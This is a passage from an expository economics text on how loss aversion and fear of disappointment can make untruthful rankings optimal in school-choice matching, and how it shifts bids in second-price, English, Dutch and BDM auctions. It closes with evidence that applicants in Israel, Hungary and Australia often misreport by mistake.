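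That last prediction is hard to believe. Few families would apply to no school at all to avoid being turned down, and a Λ of 1.72 is plausible given the estimates discussed earlier. The formula probably exaggerates how far people will go to avoid disappointment, at least when missing out means having no school.

Ida's choice now depends on what she thinks her rivals want. When Λ is 1.3, she swaps if she thinks each rival prefers West with probability 0.95. If she thought that probability was 0.5, her chance of West under the truthful list would be 40/160, and the truthful list would be best. Her tastes, her score and the rules are the same in both cases.

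### Which untruthful lists can be best

Meisner and von Wangenheim prove that an untruthful list can be strictly optimal for a loss-averse applicant if and only if it is *top-rank monotone*. A list is top-rank monotone if the schools she likes less than the one she lists first appear in her true order, and the schools she likes more appear in reverse order. The two groups can be interleaved. Having no place counts as one of the options, so leaving a school off the list means ranking it below having no place.

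With four schools, numbered from best to worst, the top-rank monotone rankings that put school 3 first are 3-2-1-4, 3-2-4-1 and 3-4-2-1, but not 3-1-2-4. Only 8 of the 24 possible rankings are top-rank monotone, including the truthful one. In Ida's case, the four lists in the table qualify. A list with only West does not, so no degree of loss aversion could lead her to submit it.

To see where this pattern comes from, we can divide the values into steps. For Ida, one step runs from 0 to 30 and another from 30 to 100. If *p* is her chance of reaching the top of a step, that step contributes its height multiplied by

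*p* − Λ*p*(1 − *p*)

to her expected utility. Adding up the steps gives the same totals as the formula based on pairs of outcomes.

When Λ is above 1, this expression is zero at *p* = 0, falls to its lowest point when *p* is half of 1 − 1/Λ, returns to zero at *p* = 1 − 1/Λ, and then rises to 1. Making a very unlikely step slightly more likely therefore hurts her, while making a likely step more likely helps her. Because a higher step is never more likely than a lower one, she wants better chances up to some level of value and worse chances above it.

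A little extra probability is worth most to her at the school nearest that level, and less the further a school is above or below that one. At Λ = 1.2, if Ida submits the swapped list, shifting a small probability from no place to East is worth 25.5 per unit of probability, while shifting it to West is worth about 14.7.

These values describe small shifts in probability, but changing the list moves a whole block of probability at once. Because the curve bends upwards, if she gains from a small move towards another list, she gains even more from the full move. The best list must therefore rank the options by the value of a little extra probability at each. The school at the turning point comes first, the worse schools keep their true order among themselves, and the better ones appear in reverse order.

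### How good a chance makes the truth best

The same curve gives simple limits on when an applicant will be truthful. Meisner and von Wangenheim show that the truthful list is optimal if it gives her a chance above 1 − 1/Λ of getting into her favourite school, and not optimal if that chance is below half of 1 − 1/Λ.

A truthful list gives her the highest possible chance of reaching each step. If her chance at the favourite exceeds 1 − 1/Λ, so do her chances at all the lower steps, and every step therefore lies where the curve is positive and rising. Lowering any of these chances, even to zero, would reduce her utility.

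Suppose her chance at the favourite is below half of 1 − 1/Λ. If she swaps her top two schools, she is as likely as before to get one of the two, so only the highest step changes. Her chance of reaching that step falls, and a lower chance is better for her on this part of the curve. The argument requires only that both schools are sometimes attainable at the same time, since otherwise the swap would change nothing.

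Between these limits, whether an applicant is truthful depends on the rest of the attainability distribution. She gains by swapping her top two schools exactly when her chance at the favourite under the truthful list, plus her chance at it after the swap, is less than 1 − 1/Λ. For Ida, the two chances sum to 16/160, so the switching point is Λ = 10/9. The general limits use only her truthful chance of 13/160, and they imply that she is truthful for any Λ up to 1.088 and untruthful for any Λ above 1.194. As in the earlier choice between a sure school and a better one, none of these conditions involves the values of the schools.

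Overconfidence therefore encourages truthfulness. Suppose Ida's Λ is 1.3, so she needs a chance of at least 0.231 at West to be sure that the truthful list is best. If she wrongly thinks her score is 1/2, she puts her chance at West at 44/160, or 0.275, and ranks it first. Her real chance of getting West is then 13/160, compared with 3/160 if she had known her score and swapped. She gains a better chance at a good school, but she also faces a larger disappointment than she foresaw, so she may not end up happier.

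Underconfidence does the opposite. A student with the same Λ who thinks her score is 1/4 when it is really 1/2 will swap the schools. This cuts her real chance of West from 44/160 to 4/160 without changing her chance of getting a place somewhere.

### When rivals lower their hopes too

Ida assumed her rivals were truthful, but they may also fear disappointment. Each student's list then affects which schools the others can get into, and so which lists they should submit. Meisner and von Wangenheim study this interaction for an elite school that everyone prefers, and find that students apply to it only if their scores are above a cutoff.

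Suppose three students, Jon, Kim and Lea, compete for one elite seat worth 100, and each also has a guaranteed place at a local school worth 30. Their scores are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each student knows only their own. If all three have a Λ of 1.5, a student will rank the elite school first only if their chance of getting in is at least 1/3.

A student with score *x* who applies beats both rivals with probability *x*², so the cutoff is the square root of 1/3, or about 0.58. Students with lower scores would also have a 1/3 chance, because they could get in if neither rival applied. They are indifferent, and we can suppose they choose the local school. All three students score below the cutoff about 19% of the time, and the elite seat then stays empty, although they would all prefer it to a local place.

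Now suppose Kim's Λ is 2, and the others know this. Kim needs a chance of 1/2, so her cutoff rises to 0.71. Jon and Lea face less competition from her, so their cutoffs fall to 0.47. If Kim scores 0.65, Jon 0.50 and Lea 0.40, only Jon applies, and he gets the seat. Kim has justified envy, because she has higher priority than Jon and prefers the elite school to the place she has. Her caution helped Jon because she would have beaten him if she had applied, and because her higher cutoff made it worthwhile for him to apply.

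The organiser can't see any of this. Deferred acceptance produces an assignment that is stable for the submitted lists, and Kim's list has the local school first. A serial dictatorship can likewise look efficient when it isn't. Suppose one student prefers West but ranks East first, and another prefers East but ranks West first. If each gets the school she ranked first, both would gain by swapping, but according to their lists each already has her first choice.

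The students who lose are those more loss averse or less confident than their peers. For example, at a Λ of 1.5, a student who has a 0.4 chance but believes it is only 0.3 gives up that chance entirely.

In *School Choice and Loss Aversion*, an earlier version of their article, Meisner and von Wangenheim add that deferred acceptance amplifies existing discrimination. Suppose a student from a disadvantaged group has her chance of admission to a school reduced from 0.36 to 0.30 by its priority rules. If she still reports truthfully, she loses six percentage points. But if her Λ is 1.5, her chance is now below the threshold of 1/3, so she stops applying to the school and loses all 36 points.

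Whether a cautious student is worse off depends on how much her feelings should count. By her own judgment she is better off, because she has traded some school quality for less disappointment. Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues (2022), in *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility*, doubt that her judgment is a good guide to her interests, and suspect that choices driven by loss aversion may be mistakes in such settings. Their view has some support, since she will attend the school for years and the disappointment may pass within weeks. But Kim's envy of Jon does not depend on this question, because it concerns only which school she would rather attend.

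### Good news when the list goes in, and schools felt separately

The formula used so far counts gains and losses once, when the result arrives. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin's approach draws on Kőszegi and Rabin's later model, from 2009, in which people feel *news utility* each time their expectations change. An applicant who starts out expecting no place gets good news as soon as she submits a list that gives her a chance of a place.

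Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues work out the consequences for an applicant with a safe district school and a chance *q* at an elite one. In the earlier example, the safe school is worth 30, the elite school is worth 100 and *q* = 0.1. The truthful list has an average value of 37, which now counts twice, once as good news at the start and once as the value of the place itself. Her total utility from that list is 74 − 6.3Λ. Ranking the safe school first gives her 60, because its value of 30 also counts twice. The truthful list is worse only if Λ is above 2.22, twice the earlier threshold of 1.11.

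In general, the threshold doubles from 1/(1 − *q*) to 2/(1 − *q*). Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues also find a point beyond which truthful reporting is never optimal for applicants whose admission chances are independent across schools and lower at the schools they like more. That point is 2/(1 − *q*)², where *q* is the chance of admission to the favourite school, so it is about 2.47 when *q* is 0.1. This result also covers applicants with a better than even chance at their favourite, whom Meisner and von Wangenheim's rule about half of 1 − 1/Λ does not cover.

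Much depends on what applicants expect at the start. Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues assume that applicants begin by expecting the outside option, and note that if they begin with higher hopes, it takes stronger loss aversion to produce untruthful lists. Suppose an applicant starts out certain that she will attend the elite school, perhaps because her family has always assumed it. Lowering her hopes by ranking the safe school first then means accepting the full loss of 70 at once, while the truthful list spares her a tenth of it. In this example, the truthful list is better for her however loss averse she is.

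Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin also let applicants feel gains and losses separately for each school. An applicant who hoped for either a music school or a science school, and gets the music school, feels a gain for the first and a loss for the second. The gain does not cancel the loss, even if she likes the music school more. In the formula, the penalty for uncertainty between two schools then depends on the sum of their values instead of the difference. For the applicant with the safe school, the penalty rises from 6.3Λ to 11.7Λ.

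The table shows how large Λ must be before she prefers to rank the safe school first, under each combination of the two assumptions.

| When she feels gains and losses | All schools on one scale | Each school felt separately |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the result arrives | 1.11 | 0.60 |
| Also when she submits the list | 2.22 | 1.20 |

These differences matter because the average estimates cited earlier put Λ at about 1 if η = 1. An applicant with that Λ would rank the safe school first under only one of the four combinations, the one with a threshold of 0.60. How common we should expect deliberate misreporting to be therefore depends on assumptions that the theory does not determine.

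One scale seems right if the schools differ mainly in quality, or if the prizes are sums of money, as in many experiments. Separate feelings seem more natural if the schools differ in kind, and then the schools' values matter again. If the elite school is worth 100 and the safe one 95, and she feels gains and losses only when the result arrives, a Λ of 0.03 is enough to make her prefer the safe one. She gives up very little by settling the question early, and she avoids hoping for two schools when she can attend only one.

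### Wanting to get what one asked for

Meisner proposes a motive that does not depend on expectations. In his model, an applicant who gets the school at position *r* on her list has utility *v* + ρ(*r*), where *v* is the value of the school to her and ρ(*r*) is an extra payoff that shrinks as *r* grows. The extra payoff could be the pleasure of telling friends that she got her first choice, or the sting of several rejections. It can also be money, because some private universities in Turkey charge lower tuition to students who rank them near the top.

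This *report-dependent utility* creates a trade-off like the one in the Boston mechanism, since an applicant may gain by ranking a school high because it is likely to take her. In Ida's example, swapping West and East raises her chance of getting the school at the top of her list from 13/160 to 67/160. But it also moves a 10/160 chance from a school worth 100 to one worth 30. The swap benefits her if getting a first choice instead of a second is worth more than 700/54, or about 13, in its own right.

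Meisner proves that any ranking of acceptable schools can be strictly optimal under some attainability distribution, however small the extra payoff and however strongly the applicant prefers one school to another. The proof uses beliefs under which her list hardly affects where she goes. Suppose she chooses last among three students, and three schools have one seat each. One school will be left, and she will get it whatever she submits. She thinks it will be West with probability 0.1, East with 0.6 and Hill with 0.3.

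Suppose Hill is worth 10 to her, and West and East are worth 100 and 30 as before. Her average school value is the same for every list, so even a tiny ρ determines which list is best. Suppose ρ is 0.02 for a first choice, 0.01 for a second and 0 for a third. The truthful list, West-East-Hill, gives her an average extra payoff of 0.008. She gets 0.015 if she instead ranks the schools from most to least likely to be left, which is East-Hill-West. Any other order would be best under some other set of probabilities.

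The theorem is limited because it shows only that, for a given payoff, some beliefs make an untruthful list optimal. If the payoff is tiny, those beliefs have to be extreme. If the applicant thought there was more than about a one in ten thousand chance that West and East would both be left, the truthful list would be best again, because ranking East first would risk losing 70 units of school value to gain 0.007. Meisner shows more generally that if every combination of attainable schools has some positive probability, a small enough report-dependent payoff leaves the truthful list optimal. A small payoff therefore threatens truthful reporting mainly among applicants with low priority, who expect to get whatever is left over and have little reason to think their list matters.

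Meisner also identifies when a student can safely report truthfully, however large her report-dependent payoff. For every position *r*, her chance of getting one of the first *r* schools on her list must be at least as high with the truthful list as with any other. Roughly, the schools she wants most must also be the ones she is most likely to get. This condition holds if she knows nothing about her priorities, considers all lists and priority rankings by others equally likely, and all schools have the same number of seats. It fails for anyone with a guaranteed place at a school that is not her favourite, because she is certain to get the first school on her list if she ranks that one first. It also tends to fail when students agree about which schools are good, since the popular schools are then hard to get into.

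Meisner's theory and the theory of disappointment often predict the same untruthful lists, but their predictions sometimes differ. The table compares the two theories, assuming that the applicant in the disappointment theory places all schools on one scale.

| Situation | Fear of disappointment | Report-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|
| She will get the same school whatever she submits | All lists are equally good | Ranking that school first is strictly best |
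| All schools are equally hard to get into | She demotes her favourite if her chance is low enough | She ranks truthfully |
| Her top two schools are almost equally good | This has no effect on whether swapping them pays | Swapping them is more attractive |

The last row separates the theories less reliably than the first. If a loss-averse applicant feels gains and losses separately for each school, a near tie makes swapping more attractive to her too. The first row avoids this problem because lists that lead to the same lottery are equally good under every version of loss aversion considered here.

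Neither form of loss aversion easily explains why some people seek out uncertainty. Applicants to German medical programmes submit three lists to three procedures. In 2018, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that some applicants deliberately submit contradictory lists, which leaves more of their outcome to chance. Someone who fears disappointment should want to avoid this. Meisner suggests that contradictory lists let applicants say afterwards that the result matched at least one of their rankings.

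## Bidders who feel losses in goods and in money separately

School applicants who judge all schools on one scale have a reason to lower their hopes only if Λ is above 1. In an auction, much weaker loss aversion can be enough. A winning bidder may feel the item as a gain and the payment as a loss, instead of combining them into one net gain. Kőszegi and Rabin's 2006 model allows for this, and most of the theory of loss-averse bidders depends on it.

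### One item, one rival and two possible prices

A bidder in a second-price auction values an item at 10. Her only rival will bid 8 with probability π and 20 otherwise. If she bids below 8, she never wins. If she bids between 8 and 20, which includes bidding her value, she buys the item for 8 with probability π. Bidding above 20 is never best if Λ is at most 1.

Suppose she feels gains and losses only on net value, which is 2 if she wins and 0 if she loses. Assuming that her bid also sets her expectations, a bid of 10 gives her an expected utility of

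2π − 2Λπ(1 − π) = 2π[1 − Λ(1 − π)].

This is never negative when Λ is at most 1, so bidding 10 is right whatever she believes about the rival.

Now suppose she feels the item and the payment separately. The uncertainty about the item costs her 10Λπ(1 − π), and the uncertainty about the payment costs her another 8Λπ(1 − π). Her expected utility is

2π − 18Λπ(1 − π) = 2π[1 − 9Λ(1 − π)].

Winning at 8 is worthwhile only if 1 − π is at most 1/(9Λ). When Λ is 0.5, π must be at least 7/9, or about 0.78. The table gives her expected utility from bidding 10 at this Λ. Staying out gives her 0.

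| Chance that the rival bids 8 | Feels net value only | Feels item and payment separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.61 |

She should therefore win at 8 if she thinks this price is very likely, and stay out if she thinks it is unlikely. On the net scale, keeping her 8 offsets most of the loss from missing the item, so only 2 is at stake. When she feels losses in the item and in money separately, she has 18 at stake for a gain of 2.

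The bidder's beliefs affect her decision only at prices fairly close to her value. With value *v*, she wants to win at a possible price *p* if 1 − π is at most (*v* − *p*)/[Λ(*v* + *p*)]. If the rival's low bid were 2 instead of 8, she would want to win at that price however unlikely it was.

### Why a bid equal to one's value loses its special status

If this bidder knew the rival's bid, she would still buy at 8 and refuse at 20. A bid of 10 is therefore a best response to each bid the rival might make, but not to every belief about those bids. In Phade and Anantharam's terms, it is dominant but not belief-dominant.

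A fixed reference point restored truthful reporting for school applicants because a better place always meant higher utility. This argument fails for a bidder who feels gains and losses in goods and money separately, because the reference point affects whether she prefers the item or the money. Suppose she values the item at 10, with η = 1 and λ = 1.5, so that Λ is again 0.5. If she expected to get nothing and pay nothing, buying at a price *p* gives her 10 − *p*, plus a felt gain of 10, minus a felt loss of 1.5*p*. The total is 20 − 2.5*p*, so she will pay at most 8.

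If she had instead been sure of buying the item for 8, going without it would mean a felt loss of 15 in goods and a felt gain of 8 in money. To avoid that, she would pay up to 11.60. If she had expected to buy at 8 with probability *q* and otherwise to get nothing, the most she would pay is 8 + 3.6*q*. This limit equals her value only when *q* is 5/9.

Once her reference point is fixed, she should bid her limit whatever she now thinks the rival will do. If the reference point is the status quo, her beliefs are irrelevant, although she bids 8 instead of 10. But if the reference point is the outcome she expected, her beliefs matter because they determined *q*.

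Which case applies may depend on timing. *Mechanism Design with News Utility* (Duraj, 2018) considers participants who learn of a mechanism, report and get the result almost at once, and so compare the result only with what they expected before they heard of the mechanism. If the result comes later, they also compare it with the lottery they chose. Rules that are truthful for ordinary participants can then stop being truthful if loss aversion is strong enough. One example is a rule that provides a public good whenever it is worth its cost. Under some conditions, a large group can restore truthfulness, because provision becomes almost certain or almost impossible and participants have little to be disappointed about.

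### Auctions for goods and auctions for cash

In most laboratory auctions, the prize is a token that the winner can exchange for an amount of money she knows in advance. This lets experimenters check bids against values, but it also means that the prize and the payment are both measured in money. Lange and Ratan (2010), in *Multi-dimensional reference-dependent preferences in sealed-bid auctions*, showed that loss-averse bidders should therefore behave differently in such experiments than in auctions for real goods.

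In a second-price auction for cash, they should bid their value if Λ is at most 1. In an auction for a good, let *F* be a bidder's chance of winning and *M* her average payment, counting a payment of zero when she loses. If she is equally loss averse about goods and money, Lange and Ratan's condition for her best bid *b* becomes

*b* = [*v*(1 − Λ + 2Λ*F*) + 2Λ*M*] / (1 + Λ).

*F* and *M* depend on *b* and on her beliefs about her rivals. A bidder with almost no chance of winning bids only (1 − Λ)/(1 + Λ) of her value, which is a third when Λ is 0.5. She hardly expects to get the item, so missing it would not hurt much, but paying for it would be an unpleasant surprise. A bidder who is almost certain to win bids more than her value, because she already counts on having the item.

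Loss aversion about money also raises bids in first-price auctions for a cash prize and lowers them in first-price auctions for a good. Ratan (2010), in *Essays in Behavioral Economics*, a dissertation that includes the joint article, explains that with a cash prize, the loss is the profit a bidder misses out on. A higher bid reduces that profit and therefore the possible loss, so bidders bid more. With a good, the payment itself is the loss, so bidders bid less. High bids in laboratory first-price auctions with cash prizes are therefore a poor guide to what loss-averse people would bid for a painting.

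A bidder who plans to resell an item may treat it as cash. Lange and Ratan also expect the effect to be weaker for goods with close substitutes, because losing the auction then matters less.

### Watching the price rise

In an ascending (or *English*) auction with ordinary preferences and private values, each bidder should stay in until the price reaches her value, and the result is the same as in a second-price auction. Von Wangenheim (2019), in *English versus Vickrey Auctions with Loss Averse Bidders*, found that the results can differ if loss-averse bidders revise their expectations as the price rises.

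With η = 1 and λ = 1.5, the bidder who values an item at 10 will pay at most 8 if she doesn't expect to win, and more if she does. In a sealed-bid auction, she bids while she still has a fair chance of winning, so she may bid above 8. In an English auction, her chance falls as the price rises and her rival stays in. Just before she drops out, she hardly expects to win, so she won't go above 8. At the start she might have liked to commit to a higher limit, but by the time the price reaches 8, she no longer wants to keep to it.

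Von Wangenheim proves that a bidder who is equally loss averse about goods and money never stays in an English auction beyond (1 + η)/(1 + ηλ) of her value. In the sealed-bid auction, every bidder bids more than this fraction of her value, except one with the lowest possible value. The English auction therefore earns the seller less. If expectations adjust too slowly to change during the auction, the two formats remain equivalent.

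The changing news is also unpleasant in itself. In another of von Wangenheim's examples, a bidder plans to stay in up to a price of 8 and thinks her rival's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Her chance of losing is 0.2 at the start, but it rises to 1/3 at a price of 4 and to 1/2 just before 6. If her rival then drops out, she gets the item, but the temporary rise in her chance of losing has lowered her utility by 0.3Λ times the item's value. She would have avoided this loss with a sealed bid, so she would prefer to have someone else bid for her and tell her only the result.

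Von Wangenheim cites a laboratory experiment by Schindler in which English auctions for real goods earned 14% less than second-price auctions. But Lucking-Reiley found no significant difference in 1999 when he sold collectable cards online, though he could not fully control who took part. Auctions for cash tokens usually show the same gap as Schindler's experiment, which this theory can explain only if bidders don't think of tokens as money. The gap could also arise because people understand English auctions better, so it is weak evidence for loss aversion.

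How fast expectations adjust is also uncertain. Smith gave people a 70% or a 10% chance of winning a water bottle, let them learn the result, and then measured how much the losers would pay for one. The amounts did not differ significantly between the two groups. This suggests that the losers had already adjusted to having no bottle, but the estimates were imprecise.

*Dutch vs. First-Price Auctions With Expectations-Based Loss-Averse Bidders* (Balzer, Rosato and von Wangenheim, 2021) finds the opposite effect in a *Dutch auction*, where the price falls until someone agrees to pay it. Each time the price falls, a bidder becomes more hopeful and more attached to the item. She therefore bids more aggressively than in a sealed first-price auction, although the two formats are equivalent for ordinary bidders.

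### Do people bid less when they have more rivals?

The number of rivals should not affect how much an ordinary bidder bids in a second-price auction, but it should affect a loss-averse bidder when the prize is a good, because more rivals reduce her chance of winning. Rosato and Tymula (2019), in *Loss Aversion and Competition in Vickrey Auctions*, calculate that when the number of bidders rises from 6 to 12, all bidders whose values are in the lowest 82% should bid less. Bidders with very high values may bid more, to avoid losing an item they expect to get.

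Rosato and Tymula tested this with 192 people at the University of Sydney. Each person bid for three goods and a cash voucher, three times per prize, in groups of 3, 6 and 12. The goods included cinema tickets, a hoodie and a mug. The vouchers were worth between 1 and 30 Australian dollars, and each person knew only the value of her own. Participants had $30 to spend in every auction, but only one auction counted for payment, and they learned no results until the end.

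| Change in the average bid | Real goods | Cash vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 12 bidders | −$1.10 | −$0.01 |
| From 6 to 12 bidders | −$0.80 | −$0.35 |

Both changes for goods were statistically significant and neither change for vouchers was, as expected if bidders feel losses in goods and in money separately. Spite and the joy of winning cannot explain this pattern, because any increase they cause in bids should be the same whatever the number of rivals.

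Another possible explanation is the winner's curse. Winning against 11 rivals is a worse sign about an item's value than winning against two, so a sensible bidder bids less when there are more rivals. To test this, Rosato and Tymula told half of the participants that the others were bidding for real goods, without saying which ones. Bids for the T-shirt and the mug were still significantly lower with 12 bidders than with 3, but the drop for cinema tickets was not significant.

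The results for individuals are less consistent. When the number of bidders rose from 3 to 12, people lowered their bids for goods in 166 cases, raised them in 152 and left them unchanged in 258. The average fell because the cuts were larger than the increases. Under the theory, people with high values may raise their bids, but anyone who bids less against five rivals than against two must bid even less against 11. About 11% of participants violated this or another of the theory's predictions.

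The $30 limit also complicates the results, since 17% of all bids were at the limit. When Rosato and Tymula excluded people who said the limit had constrained them, the effect remained significant only for the mug. They suspect this removed many of the people who most wanted the goods. Only about a third of the voucher bids equalled the voucher's value, so many participants did not follow the dominant strategy even where loss aversion gave them no reason to depart from it.

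Eisenhuth and Grunewald reached a different conclusion in *Auctions with Loss Averse Bidders* (2018). They compared first-price auctions with *all-pay auctions*, in which everyone pays their bid whether they win or lose. If bidders feel losses in goods and in money separately, the all-pay auction should earn more than the first-price auction, because it removes a bidder's uncertainty about how much she will pay. The results instead supported a single scale for goods and money. Rosato and Tymula point out that each participant bid in ten auctions for cash but only one for a real good, and that different people took part in the two formats, so the experiment may have been less likely to detect separate feelings.

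### Asking a buyer to name her price

To measure how much one person would pay for a good when there are no other bidders, researchers usually use the *Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure*, introduced in 1964. The buyer states the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is below the amount she stated, she buys the good at that price. Otherwise she buys nothing. This is a second-price auction against a random number, so an ordinary buyer should state her true value whatever the range of possible prices.

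Karni and Safra had shown that truthful reporting in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism requires expected utility when the prize is itself a lottery. Horowitz argued in *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism is not necessarily incentive compatible* (2006) that truthful reporting can fail to be optimal even for an ordinary good such as a mug. A buyer who knows what the mug is worth to her still doesn't know whether she will get it or what she will pay, so the value she states determines which lottery she faces. If she does not rank lotteries by expected utility, the best value to state may depend on how the experimenter draws the price.

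We can see how much this might matter by applying the best-bid formula to an example. A buyer values a mug at 10, has a Λ of 0.3, and feels losses in the mug and in money separately. The price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and an upper limit.

| Upper limit of the price range | Her best statement |
|---|---|
| 15 | 10.00 |
| 20 | 7.95 |
| 40 | 6.35 |

A wider range makes her less likely to get the mug, so she becomes less attached to it and states a lower value. When the upper limit is 15, the value she states matches her true value only by coincidence.

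Banerji and Gupta (2014), in *Detection, Identification, and Estimation of Loss Aversion*, used this effect to test for loss aversion. They assigned people to one of two price ranges, both starting at zero, and had them bid for a bar of dark chocolate. As the theory predicts, people bid less when the upper limit was higher. The working-paper version, *Do Auction Bids Betray Expectations-Based Reference Dependent Preferences?*, notes that the effect would not appear if people had ordinary preferences or compared outcomes with the status quo. The result counts against a simple anchoring explanation, in which higher possible prices would raise bids.

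Banerji and Gupta estimated a Λ of 0.283 from these bids. At that value, the bidder in the opening example should stay out unless she thinks there is at least a 61% chance that her rival will bid 8. So beliefs could matter even when loss aversion is well below 1. Eisenhuth and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at 0.42, and Ratan found that values between 0.9 and 1 best fitted older data from first-price auctions for cash.

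### Other reasons why stated values might shift

Other experiments have found that the range of prices affects the values people state. Bohm reported in *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* that the upper limit influenced sellers' asking prices. He warned that studies with limits far above what any real buyer would pay may have produced biased estimates. Tymula, Woelbert and Glimcher (2013), in *Flexible valuations for consumer goods as measured by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism*, found frequent and sizeable shifts in the values people stated for consumer goods. They thought misunderstanding of the procedure was an unlikely cause.

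Cason and Plott took the opposite view in 2014. They proposed that people may bid badly because they don't recognise what game they are playing, as Bull, Courty and colleagues recount in *Failure of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects*. Someone who thinks she will pay the amount she states, for example, has good reason to state less than her value and to consider which prices are likely. This explanation predicts shifts in bids for cash prizes as well as for goods, and experimenters have found such shifts for items with an assigned cash value. Loss aversion on a single money scale does not predict them when Λ is at most 1.

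Mamadehussene and Sguera offered another explanation in *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* (2023). People may need effort to work out what a good is worth to them, and the range of prices affects whether that effort is worthwhile. Suppose a buyer knows that a mug is worth somewhere between 5 and 15 to her. If prices run from 0 to 20, half of them fall in the range where knowing its value more exactly could change whether she should buy. If they run from 0 to 200, only one in twenty does, and she may as well state a rough guess. Her answers can then shift with the price range even though the procedure gives her no reason to lie.

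This explanation also fits some of Rosato and Tymula's results. The number of rivals could affect how hard people think about what a hoodie is worth to them, whereas a cash voucher has its value written on it. The difference between goods and vouchers therefore does not by itself show that people were avoiding disappointment. Loss aversion has the advantage of predicting that bids for goods will usually fall, while less careful thought could raise or lower them.

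Even a buyer who fears disappointment may answer truthfully if she considers each price separately. Healy's *Explaining the BDM* presents the procedure as a list of choices between the good and various amounts of money. The experimenter picks one of these choices at random and carries it out. Truthful answers are best for anyone who never chooses a dominated gamble. Truthfulness requires expected utility only if the buyer also merges the random pick and its consequences into one overall lottery. The buyer in the table does merge them, because she cares about her overall chance of getting the mug. If she instead considered only whether she would rather have the mug or 8 in cash, the other prices would not affect her answer.

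## The case that untruthful reports are mistakes

Most economists explain untruthful lists without appealing to disappointment, as Meisner and von Wangenheim acknowledge. In the usual account, applicants have ordinary preferences, so the proof that beliefs don't matter applies to them. Ranking truthfully is best for them, whatever they expect others to do, but some fail to see this.

### Turning down free money

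Researchers usually can't tell whether an applicant's list is untruthful, because only the applicant knows what she wants. But a few admissions systems let applicants rank the same programme twice, once with funding and once without. An applicant who ranks the unfunded version higher, or lists only that version, is almost certainly misreporting.

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, found many such lists among applicants to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel, which use a form of deferred acceptance. Their working paper, *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, reports that in every email from the matching system, the organisers told applicants to submit their true preferences and warned that anything else could only hurt them. The lists were secret, and the scholarships were prestigious and came with no conditions.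 For master's students, they were worth between about $2,000 and $23,000 a year. Even so, 19% of the applicants whose lists could reveal the mistake submitted such a list.

Hungary uses deferred acceptance to place about 100,000 college applicants a year, some of them with a tuition waiver. Applicants pay a fee for each programme they list, so adding the funded version of a programme they have already listed costs nothing. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of applicants left out a funded version they could have added for free. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices cost the applicant money, $6,600 on average.

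The 11% is a share of all applicants, including the many who listed only funded places and so could not reveal the mistake. In an earlier draft, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018), Shorrer and Sóvágó put the share at 27% among applicants who listed at least one unfunded place.

Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, studied college admissions in the Australian state of Victoria. Students could apply for a course at full fees of about A$17,000 a year, at reduced fees of about A$7,000, or both. A list could hold only 12 courses, so the system was not fully strategy-proof. But an applicant who listed fewer than 12 could not gain by including the full-fee version of a course and leaving out the reduced-fee version.

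The table's figures for all three countries come from a later article, *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2023). The Hungarian row covers only applicants in their last year of high school, who made fewer costly mistakes than older applicants.

| Country | Applicants whose lists could reveal the mistake | Applicants who made it | Applicants whose own result it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
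| Israel | 672 | 130 (19%) | 3 to 10 |
| Hungary | 92,777 | 15,653 (17%) | 669 to 1,479 |
| Australia | 2,915 | 1,009 (35%) | 14 to 201 |

The last column gives ranges because nobody knows where these applicants would have ranked the funded version. The low end of each range applies if they would have ranked it just above the unfunded version, and the high end applies if they would have ranked it first.

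Among 289 Israeli applicants who listed several programmes offered both with and without funding, 24 ranked the funded version higher at one programme but not at another. Some applicants might have had a reason to dislike funding, but a general dislike would not produce such lists.

Experience with a mechanism doesn't eliminate misreporting either. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) recruited American medical students who had just gone through the national system that assigns new doctors to hospitals. Its organisers invest heavily in tutorials about how it works. A significant fraction of the students still misreported their preferences in a similar experimental task, as Kloosterman and Troyan (2024) recount in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*.

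### What applicants thought they were doing

In a 2014 survey of Israeli applicants, 18% thought there was a strategic advantage in ranking programmes where they had a better chance of admission, even though the question included a reminder that the organisers had said there was none. Most of these respondents could not explain what the advantage was. Another 21% correctly answered that there was no advantage but could not explain why.

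Hassidim and colleagues telephoned applicants the following year. Of 53 respondents whose lists contained the mistake, 29 admitted to it. Their most common reasons were that their chances of funding were slim and that they wanted to improve their chances of admission. Only three mentioned misunderstanding or mistrusting the system. But an applicant who thinks giving up a scholarship will help her get in has misunderstood the system.

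Many parents interviewed in Denver and New Orleans for a 2015 report by Gross, DeArmond and Denice knew that officials had advised them to rank schools in their true order of preference. Few trusted the advice, and parents commonly followed strategies based on their own inaccurate ideas of how the matching worked.

### How a mistake can depend on beliefs

Applicants who misunderstand the rules may base their lists on what they expect others to do, even though their best list doesn't depend on it. Suppose an applicant values West at 100, East at 30 and no place at 0. The city uses deferred acceptance, but she thinks schools admit applicants who rank them first before considering anyone else, as in the Boston mechanism. She believes her chance of getting into East is 0.8 if she ranks it first, but only 0.2 if she ranks it second and West rejects her. She also expects West to be full if she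 ranks it second.

If *p* is her chance at West, she thinks that ranking West first is worth 100*p* + 6(1 − *p*) and that ranking East first is worth 24, so she ranks West first only if she thinks *p* is above 0.19. Like Ida in the earlier example, she gives up on the better school when she expects strong competition, but not because she fears disappointment. Under the real rules, ranking West first can keep her out of East only if she gets into West.

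Some applicants seem to reason like this. In a 2015 survey by the American residency programme, 5% of final-year students at American medical schools said they had ranked hospitals by how likely they were to be accepted. Among the other applicants, who generally have weaker prospects, 17% said so.

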